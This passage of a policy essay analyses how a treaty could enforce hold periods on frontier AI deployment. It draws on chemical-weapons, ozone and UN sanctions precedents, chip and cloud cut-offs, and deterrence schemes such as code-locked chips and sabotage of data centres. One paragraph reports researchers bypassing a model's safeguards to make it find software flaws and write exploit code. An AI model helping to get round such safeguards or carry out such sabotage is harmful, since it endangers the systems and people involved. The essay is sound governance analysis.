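### Speed and the risk of a wrong ruling

Treaties commonly set deadlines for the accused state but less often for the council, where they matter more, as the IAEA's 454 days show. The test-ban treaty's rules for its full conference, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, are a useful model. If members can't reach consensus, the president defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker agreement, and then they vote. This prevents endless consultation, but the vote can still fail, and a council can still keep the item off its agenda.

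A stronger rule would let the inspectors' finding stand unless a majority of the council rejects it within a week. Under that rule, blocking the June 2025 finding on Iran would have taken 18 votes, and only three governments voted against it. The World Trade Organization goes further. Its members can reject a panel's ruling only by consensus, so even the country that won would have to agree.

But an inspector's mistake could then become a ruling because nobody organised the votes to stop it. A standing panel of experts could check the report first. It might have nine members from different countries, with three drawn by lot for each case, none of them from State A or its accuser. The three would hear State A's reply, apply the 90% standard and publish any dissent. A state could disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working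 in December 2019 when too few members remained. Letting members serve until their successors arrive would prevent that.

Experts would probably be less political than governments, though not entirely apolitical. The IAEA's Board has used its discretion unevenly. In 2004 it learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. It expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. There were respectable reasons to treat South Korea differently, since it had cooperated and the quantities were minute, but it was also an American ally. Trapp says the chemical weapons system handled compliance problems well until the attacks in Syria and the poisoning in Salisbury, England, divided its member states along geopolitical lines. An early AI deployment by a great power would divide a council at least as badly.

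Iran makes a more serious charge, that a finding can serve as cover for an attack. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, pointed out in a letter to Board members that bombing began less than 24 hours after the June 2025 vote, as Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports. The unexplained uranium went back years, so the timing does not show that the finding was wrong. But because of this risk, a council that rules on State A should expect other governments to use its words for their own purposes, and should state exactly what it has found and what it has not.

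Temporary orders carry the most risk of abuse because they come before anyone has established the facts. MIRI's draft would let its agency pause a training run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities, until the agency judged it safe to continue. If an agency had the same open-ended power over deployment, states would be tempted to use it to slow down their rivals. If State A's 20 million users each paid $20 a month, a mistaken 14-day pause would cost the developer about $190 million. The expert panel should therefore issue the order, rather than the accuser's allies on the council. The order should lapse after 14 days unless the panel renews it on new evidence. A common fund could compensate a developer found innocent.

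An international court can issue an emergency order within weeks. Ukraine asked the International Court of Justice for one against Russia on 26 February 2022, and 18 days later, on 16 March, the court told Russia to suspend its invasion. The order was legally binding, but Russia ignored it.

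## Penalties the treaty body and the Security Council can impose

Once the treaty body has ruled that State A deployed early, it can publish the finding, help State A comply, withdraw rights and benefits the treaty provides, ask the other parties to act together, or refer the case to the UN Security Council. The treaty body has no police and can't seize a data centre.

The harsher options all appear in one article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. If a state misses a deadline set by the Executive Council, the conference of all the parties may suspend that state's rights. If a breach could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures. The conference must bring especially grave cases to the UN.

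| Measure | Who could trigger it | How fast it works | What it would cost State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | The secretariat, without a vote | Days | Embarrassment and perhaps some customers |
| Compliance plan with technical help | A committee, or State A itself | Months under the Montreal Protocol | Some freedom, since others check its progress |
| Loss of votes and offices | The conference, on the council's advice | Nine months for Syria, from the council's first request | Influence over the treaty body |
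| Loss of treaty benefits | The conference | Six years for North Korea, from its first breach | Little, unless it depends on them |
| Call for joint measures | The conference | As fast as each government chooses to act | Depends on how many join in |
| Referral to the Security Council | The council or the conference | Sanctions can follow within days, or never | Potentially a great deal, unless someone vetoes |

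Publishing the treaty body's findings takes little effort and should be automatic, because otherwise governments would bargain over whether to publish. Publication might work better against a company than against a state. A government that proudly announced the release on day 50 would probably not mind more publicity, but a bank using State A's model would have to explain to its own regulator why it relies on a system that a treaty body has found unlawful.

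### Help before punishment

The Montreal Protocol's parties designed their procedure mainly for states that want to comply but can't. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a party can complain about another party, the secretariat can raise a problem it finds in a state's data, or a state can report itself. A committee of ten parties establishes the facts and looks for an "amicable solution". States involved in the case can't help draft the committee's recommendation. All the parties then decide what to do. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* lists assistance, cautions, and suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

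Most cases end without a penalty. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (2026), which covers a meeting in Bangkok in July, six countries that had seemed to exceed their limits later sent corrected figures. One of them, Zambia, had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as ingredients. Israel reported its own breach. During the war it had lifted import limits on HCFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, for defence and medical uses. Its consumption, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, was 4.33 tonnes in 2024, against a limit of 1.60, and fell to 0.47 in 2025. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which had exceeded a limit on a different group of gases, offered to comply by 2035. The parties rejected that as too slow, and the country submitted a new plan to comply by 2027.

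The parties to the Montreal Protocol first suspended a member's rights in November 2025, when they banned trade in HCFCs with North Korea, which had first exceeded its limits in 2019. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), North Korea had promised to stop producing HCFCs by 2023 but made 24.77 tonnes that year. Before the ban, the protocol's Implementation Committee had asked North Korea five times to explain itself, and the parties had cautioned it three times.

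The ban probably has little effect on North Korea, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to it after 2021. In December 2025 North Korea called the ban unacceptable and said its plan had depended on foreign equipment and technology that never arrived. It later blamed UN sanctions. This is partly an excuse, but the Ozone Secretariat, which cannot lift the sanctions, confirms that they had stopped aid projects there. The Security Council's sanctions had therefore removed the help that the ozone treaty's procedure relied on.

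Political disputes can stall even a cooperative procedure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that a dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on the committee delayed the end of the parties' November 2025 meeting in Nairobi. Five of the committee's ten seats stayed empty until they were filled at an extraordinary meeting in July 2026.

The Montreal procedure is much too slow for an early deployment. The secretariat has two weeks to pass on a complaint, and the accused state has three months to answer. If a rival complained on day 52, State A could wait until about day 157 to reply. State A also doesn't need technical help to keep a model switched off.

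Help would suit other breaches better. A small country with one large data centre might have no regulator who can tell which models run there, and training one would do more good than a penalty. Leniency for self-reporting is also worth copying. If State A told the treaty body within 24 hours that its developer had deployed early, and stopped the deployment, it could get a compliance plan instead of a penalty. That would give governments a reason to report their own companies, provided the leniency did not extend to a government that had ordered the release.

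### Syria's lost votes

The chemical weapons organisation has suspended a member's rights only once, in the case of Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used and the sites they came from, disclose any other chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. In October the director-general reported that Syria had done none of this.

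On 21 April 2021, four years after the attacks, the conference took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for the council and to hold any office, as set out in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). DW reported a vote of 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, well over the two thirds required. Syria remained a member, with all its duties, and could still attend meetings.

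The Assad government still did not cooperate after it lost its voting rights. In November 2023 the conference recommended collective measures for the first time, asking members to stop certain chemicals and dual-use equipment from reaching Syria (OPCW, 2023). Only 69 states voted for this, with 10 against and 45 abstaining, according to The Republic's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote*. The recommendation was not binding, and each government was to act under its own laws.

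Syria cooperated only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by that government. In June 2026 the new government added undeclared facilities and munitions to Syria's declaration. On 9 July the council restored Syria's rights by consensus.

Syria had not met the original conditions by then. The 2021 decision required it to complete all the measures demanded in 2020, but most of the inspectors' questions were still open, as Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In November 2025, the conference had allowed the council to weigh Syria's progress instead. It also stated that its decision set no precedent, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The exception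 was sensible, because keeping the penalty would have punished a new government for its predecessor's conduct. But a treaty should probably allow for partial restoration from the start. State A might recover its vote when it withdraws the model, and its right to hold office when inspectors have finished their work.

i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, which seems fair for a country with one vote among 193. Votes would be worth more on a small AI council. On MIRI's 15-member council, a suspended power could not help to decide whom to inspect next. On the two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose, neither country could lose its vote without consenting to it.

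### Withdrawing what the treaty provides

Wasil and colleagues observe that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies attract members by supporting peaceful uses of the technology they regulate, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. A treaty body that gives a state models or computing power can penalize it by withdrawing them. In March 2007 the IAEA's Board froze or cut 22 of the agency's 55 technical aid projects in Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

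This penalty would be poorly targeted because it would most hurt states without their own developers. Such a state might lose the model its hospitals use. State A has less to lose because it hosts a frontier developer and would be supplying shared models rather than receiving them.

State A does need the treaty body's permission to deploy its next model lawfully. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change offers a precedent. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Under the same rule, 40 days of early deployment would add 52 days to the hold period of State A's next model. The penalty would start automatically, grow with the offence and fall on the developer that gained from it. But State A could also ignore the longer hold, or leave the treaty. Canada, which was far above its Kyoto limit, announced in December 2011 that it was withdrawing.

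### The Security Council and the veto

A treaty body can send a case to the Security Council, but can't tell it what to do. Wasil and colleagues stress that the IAEA can't take action itself against a state that breaks the rules. The Security Council can act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can order temporary measures, impose sanctions such as trade bans and asset freezes, or authorise military force. Every UN member must carry out its decisions, including states that never joined the AI treaty.

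The Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could presumably do the same for a dangerous AI model. It can also act fast. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and by 6 August the Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq. At that speed, State A could face sanctions before it received an ordinary inspection report.

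But a resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. The Charter requires a member to abstain in its own case when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is deciding on sanctions or force. If State A were the United States or China, it could therefore veto its own punishment. On 25 February 2022, the day after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia similarly vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw. Removing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

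A permanent member can also protect its allies. In September 2013 the Council decided unanimously that any use of chemical weapons in Syria would lead to measures under Chapter VII. In February 2017 nine members voted for sanctions over such attacks, but Russia and China vetoed them. The 2013 decision had no effect because the Council still needed a new vote to impose the measures.

Referral to the Security Council would therefore mainly threaten states that have neither a permanent seat nor a permanent member willing to protect them. It could still be useful, for instance if a developer moved its model weights to a small country outside the treaty and both the United States and China objected. If the United States or China itself deployed a system early, it could veto any penalty, and referral would lead only to a debate.

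### Snapback

In 2015, Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal, but provided for their automatic return, known as snapback. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the process starts when a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions return unless the Council votes within 30 days to continue the relief, so a permanent member can use its veto to restore them.

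A permanent member can normally block sanctions with a veto. Under this rule, sanctions would apply unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them off, and a permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that resolution. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran just by voting no.

Britain, France and Germany started the process in late August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A later attempt to delay the sanctions also failed, and they returned on 27 September.

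Russia and China say this had no legal effect. They argue that the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and that the three European countries lost the right to use its procedures by breaking their own commitments under it. China's ambassador also told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, as Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* reports. The expiry argument depends on the argument about the Europeans' rights because, under the resolution, its restrictions do not lapse if the old sanctions have already returned.

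This dispute was foreseeable, because the United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members had objected that it was no longer a participant. The resolution named the original participants but assigned no one to decide whether one of them had lost its rights.

Snapback restored the sanctions on paper without needing a vote, but running them still requires votes and appointments. The committee that oversees them has no chair and can't work. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for its panel of experts, and by then they had also rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but governments that disagree can trade with Iran with less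 risk that a UN panel will report them.

### Could an AI treaty copy it?

The UN sanctions on Iran could snap back into force because they already existed. No such sanctions exist for AI deployment, so the Security Council would have to adopt a list of penalties in advance and provide that they take effect after a breach unless it votes to block them. That resolution could pass only if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

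The Security Council's permanent members accepted snapback sanctions against Iran in 2015, but an AI version that covered every party would also apply to them. If China accused the United States of deploying early, China could veto any resolution to stop the penalties, and the United States could do the same to China. Neither is likely to give a rival that power. Using an independent panel's finding as the trigger, instead of a government's accusation, would be fairer, but a great power might still object to giving up its veto over sanctions on itself. A resolution that exempted the permanent members might pass, but it would not cover the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers.

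A more realistic version would leave out the Security Council, so that no permanent member could veto the penalties, and would require a vote to block penalties rather than to impose them. Once the panel found a breach, State A would automatically lose its council vote and face a longer hold on its next model, unless two thirds of the other members voted within a week to prevent it. States could add their own trade restrictions, but each would need a domestic law allowing its government to impose them on the basis of the panel's finding.

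Three details of Resolution 2231 would need changing:

- **The waiting period.** Even under the faster procedure described earlier, the ruling on State A comes on day 74. Thirty more days would delay the penalties until day 104, two weeks after the original hold ended. With a seven-day period they would start on day 81.
- **The right to trigger it.** The treaty should specify whether a state that is itself in breach can still start the process, and who decides. Making the panel's finding the trigger largely avoids this question.
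- **The monitoring.** The inspectors who check the penalties should keep their mandate and budget until the parties vote to end them. If a mandate needs renewing every year, a minority with a veto can end it by doing nothing.

Automatic penalties are also harder to stop when they are imposed by mistake. The two-thirds vote offers some protection, and the treaty could let State A ask the panel to reconsider on new evidence. Even so, automatic penalties should be limited to ones the treaty body can easily reverse, such as the loss of voting rights, and should not include a ban on all trade.

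### Ordering a model switched off

None of these penalties removes the model from use. That happens only if someone tells the developer to stop and the developer obeys.

A few international bodies can order companies to suspend or restrict their activities. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the deep ocean floor, can issue emergency orders to suspend a company's operations if they threaten serious harm to the marine environment. The companies hold contracts with the authority, and that part of the seabed belongs to no state. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only on the EU market. It can rely on national courts and heavy fines to enforce its orders.

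An AI secretariat would have neither advantage. State A's data centres are on its own territory, protected by its police. The treaty could still make the expert panel's orders legally binding there. Before joining, State A would pass a law requiring its regulator to apply any such order within 24 hours, without reconsidering whether it was justified. The developer would then be breaking national law if it ignored the order. Anthropic's shutdown of two models on the US government's instructions in June 2026 shows that a host state can get a company to comply. States that hold copies of the weights would need the same law, or the developer could move its customers to a data centre abroad.

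The order should usually require the developer to return its users to the previous approved model. Switching off the service might leave hospitals and banks without a system they depend on, and a government would find it easier to refuse an order that caused such harm. Inspectors could check the change with the same methods they used to find the breach.

If State A itself ordered the release, its regulator would probably ignore the panel. The only way round the host state would be to build chips that stop working unless they receive a new authorisation code every week, with the treaty body holding one of the keys. If State A held another of the required keys, it could protect itself by refusing to use it. If it held none, a stolen key or a hostile majority could disable its hospitals and its army. A government would have to accept that danger before it had broken any rule, and could still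 try to build or buy chips that don't need the codes.

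## Measures states can take themselves: trade, chips, suspension and force

If the council deadlocks and a veto blocks the Security Council, other governments can still act on their own. They can stop selling chips to State A, close their markets to its model, suspend their own treaty duties or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. Most trade measures need nobody else's permission. But each government decides how far to go, and one that depends on State A's technology may do very little.

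### Closing the market

The Montreal Protocol used trade bans to encourage countries to join. From 1990 its parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. A later ban covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could be exempted from the bans by showing that it met the same limits. South Korea, a big exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified. It is hard to say how much the trade bans contributed, because in 1990 the parties also agreed to help pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

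The bans mattered because the protocol could not enter into force until countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so outsiders lost access to most of the market. The 20 countries behind the September appeal could copy the bans, but if the United States and China stayed out, the 20 would mostly cut themselves off from the best models. An AI treaty could also copy the entry rule, so that no trade ban starts until the states that host two thirds of the world's AI computing power have joined.

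The Financial Action Task Force influences countries without banning anything. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering, which leads banks to check those countries' transactions more closely. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. That is a very large effect, and some earlier studies found hardly any. Still, Pakistan, which was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022, passed a series of new laws to get off it.

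Aviation safety ratings also work slowly. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, while US airlines could still add theirs. Mexico amended its aviation law and got its rating back 28 months after the downgrade. An AI version might let State A's developer keep its foreign customers but sign up no new ones until State A passed an audit. This seems a good way to deal with a state whose regulator is weak, but it would do little about a single release on day 50.

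A government can block a single service much faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Meanwhile, many Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Banks and hospitals would be less likely to do that. If half of State A's 20 million users were in countries that blocked the new model, and each paid $20 a month, the developer would lose up to $200 million a month. The block should leave the previous approved model available.

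World trade rules limit how far a government can discriminate between countries, with an exception for security. The treaty should list the trade measures it permits, so that governments don't have to stretch that exception to justify them.

### Chips and cloud services

Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* concludes that controlling the supply would be easy because all these firms are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Friedman disagrees, arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests of their own and would bargain for exemptions or security guarantees. Friedman seems to be right, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South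 Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the treaty's agency would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between parties, would depend on how likely the buyer was to divert the machines or leave the treaty.

Cutting off chip sales would take a long time to hurt a state that already has plenty of chips. Suppose State A, which has 600,000, buys 120,000 a year and retires 20,000. If every supplier stopped selling on day 74, the date of the ruling under the faster procedure, State A would have about 5,300 fewer chips by day 90 than it would have had otherwise, or less than 1% of its stock. After a year it would have 580,000 instead of 700,000, a shortfall of 17%, and it could keep running the new model throughout.

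Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness in their plan. Existing chips shorten the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a dangerous system once it stopped complying with the treaty. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other states plenty of time to intervene. The plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on inspections and political will instead of a long breakout time.

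Cutting off chips also invites retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. Both governments suspended these measures in November. As of July 2026 the US had added no one to the blacklist since October, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from a Washington think tank in S&P Global (2026). The truce with China is probably part of the reason.

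Cloud services are much quicker to cut off. If State A's developer rents servers in State B, State B can order their owner to switch them off the same day. This doesn't work if the developer has its own data centres at home. Governments may also lack the legal power to give such an order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that American export controls have traditionally not covered foreigners' remote use of software. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access to controlled technology.

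### The shutdown of June 2026

The fastest cut-off of a frontier model so far came from the developer's own government. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

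Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could reproduce the demonstration, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and, as Rozenshtein recounts, that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

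On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

State A's government could stop the new model worldwide just as quickly on day 51. But the US order cut off Americans as well as the foreigners it was aimed at, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost tools they had been using for cyber defence. The order affected Americans because it restricted access by nationality, which a company can't easily check. An order that named countries would be easier to limit to its targets, because companies already block users by country, as OpenAI did in Italy.

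A treaty would need a firmer legal basis than this order had. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the company has exported anything, since a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. The letter also covered nearly all foreigners, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries. A proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a frontier model slowed or shut down after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). That power wouldn't cover an early deployment that had not yet harmed anyone.

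Other governments have reason both to want this power used and to worry about it. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the end of the controls by saying the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. No other party to a treaty would accept that as a safety standard. A country whose hospitals run on an American model now knows that Washington can switch that model off without warning, and may prefer to buy from someone else.

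### Suspension, countermeasures and withdrawal

International law lets a state stop observing a treaty that another party has seriously broken. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties calls this a material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the other party may suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every party, a rule that lawyers usually illustrate with disarmament treaties.

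That last rule would probably cover early deployment, since a rival that kept waiting would fall further behind. But suspending a hold period means deploying early too. If State C responded to State A's release by releasing its own untested model, State A would lose some of its advantage, and the public would face two risky models instead of one. In 2019 the United States suspended and then left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles because Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. Russia kept the missile, and in 2025 it said it would no longer limit itself either.

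States can also suspend only part of a treaty. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States withheld data on its missiles and stopped admitting Russian inspectors, but said it would stay within the warhead limits. State C could likewise stop sharing its declarations with State A while still holding its own models for 90 days. This would weaken verification, but it would be better than a second early release. An AI treaty should let parties suspend benefits and exchanges of information, but not safety conditions.

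A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as breaking a trade agreement, that a state takes to make another state stop acting illegally. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001. State C would first have to ask State A to comply, although it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when State A complies. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube's water after Hungary unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project.

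Many responses do not have to be justified as countermeasures. Refusing to sell chips to State A, for example, is unfriendly but lawful unless State C has promised to sell them. Responses that would break an obligation do need that justification, but it is unclear which states an early deployment injures, and the International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. The treaty could settle this by declaring that every party has an interest in the hold period.

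State A might try to avoid all this by leaving the treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it one day before it took effect, and in January 2003 claimed it had only one day left to wait. Three months is about as long as State A's hold period, so with that notice period State A could give notice on the day its developer finished training a model and release the model three months later without doing any of the tests.

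MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to give up its large groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. Neither the United States nor China is likely to sign that. A milder clause could keep the hold period and safety conditions in force for every model the state's developers trained before its withdrawal took effect.

### Data centres that a rival can disable

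Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, countries would go on building data centres while the agreement lasted, so if it collapsed they could race towards superintelligence much faster than before. Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Plan A would therefore give each side the ability to destroy the other's new data centres, which would return both to roughly the computing power they started with.

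Kokotajlo suggests doing this in two ways at once. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. The staff would probably wreck the chips before foreign troops arrived. Kokotajlo thinks a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than missiles hitting data centres outside Washington, and expects that some countries would accept the risk in return for money or part ownership. Friedman finds the idea unrealistic and objects that it treats the host countries merely as convenient locations.

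Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so expensive that nobody would threaten it over a tariff, which would also make it far too expensive a response to State A's 40 days. For smaller disputes, Kokotajlo expects ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs and export controls, and accepts that rivals might do nothing if a project looked only moderately dangerous.

The main doubt raised in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is whether any country would destroy a violator's data centres, even in an emergency. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it protects the violator. If the US broke the treaty, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own. The violator might also copy its model weights elsewhere before an attack.

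If nobody pressed the button, the plan could make matters worse. Forethought uses the plan's own figures, in which computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst after a collapse in 2033 would therefore be 25 times faster (5²), and one after a collapse in 2040 about 600 times faster (5⁴).

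Forethought considers having AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would go against Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, and a single false alarm could start a war. A more attractive option is to stop building data centres and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but points out that a country can't uninvent an algorithm the way it can destroy a data centre. The choice depends largely on whether governments would carry out the threat to bomb data centres. The history of nuclear deterrence offers little guidance, because nobody has had to carry out a nuclear threat.

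### Sabotage and force

MIRI's draft explicitly permits force. If a party had credible evidence that someone was trying to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, it could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, even against a state that never joined. Except in an emergency, it would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre.

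The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. State A's release on day 50 would not qualify as grounds for an attack unless the model was superintelligent or its training had broken the draft's limits.

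Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence from 2025, holds that even without a treaty, rivals would use sabotage to stop any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. They might secretly spoil its training runs or, in the worst case, strike its data centres. The theory's proponents think this threat already shapes relations between the AI superpowers, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

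The theory fits training better than deployment. A large training run occupies known buildings for weeks or months, and an attacker can ruin it by damaging one site. A finished model is a file, so an attack on day 55 would have to reach every copy.

Escalation is also hard to control. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, so it has a reason to strike early on weak evidence, and its rival has a reason to hide its data centres. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. After the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025, it also suspended cooperation with international inspectors.

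International law mostly prohibits such attacks. The UN Charter forbids force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. MIRI argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive. Many governments accept pre-emptive force only against an imminent attack, if at all, and training a model in a data centre falls far short of that. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. States that signed MIRI's draft could promise not to treat an attack as aggression, but their promise would not bind other states, and the Charter takes precedence over other treaties.

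A deployment treaty should state that a finding of early deployment never justifies force. Governments would then have less reason to fear that letting inspectors in could lead to an attack, as Iran says happened in its case.

### Once the weights are public

If State A's developer had published the weights on day 50 instead of offering a service, several of these measures would lose most of their value.

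| Measure | If only the developer has the weights | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order by the host government | Stops the model within hours | Stops only the developer's own service |
| Market ban | Cuts the developer's foreign income | Can still keep banks, hospitals and other regulated users away from the model |
| Cloud cut-off | Works if the developer rents servers abroad | Limits large-scale use if most cloud companies take part |
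| Chip cut-off | Takes a year or more to matter | Slows large users but hardly affects small ones |
| Codes held by a rival | Can stop whole data centres | Can't stop chips that work without codes |
| Sabotage or force | Might interrupt the service | Can't destroy all the copies |

Cloud companies would become the most useful point of control, because few people own enough chips to run a frontier model for thousands of users. They could refuse to load any file with the published model's fingerprint. A customer could change the fingerprint by rounding the numbers in the file, so the companies would also have to test how unfamiliar models behave. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone builds a model that is dangerous merely to run. They warn that governments would have to control such a model's use as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures.

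The June shutdown shows that a government may gain little by withdrawing one model when others can do the same work. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Moonshot has usually published the weights of its Kimi models, and Washington cannot withdraw published weights. Other states could still punish State A for publishing weights by closing their markets or withholding chips, but State A could no longer end the breach by complying.

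## Whether penalties would deter early deployment

A government that is tempted to deploy early will weigh what it expects to gain against what it expects other states to do about it. Let G be the gain, d the probability that someone detects the early deployment, r the probability that other states respond once they know, and L the loss that a response would cause. The expected loss is d × r × L, so the threat of penalties deters the government if

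G < d × r × L

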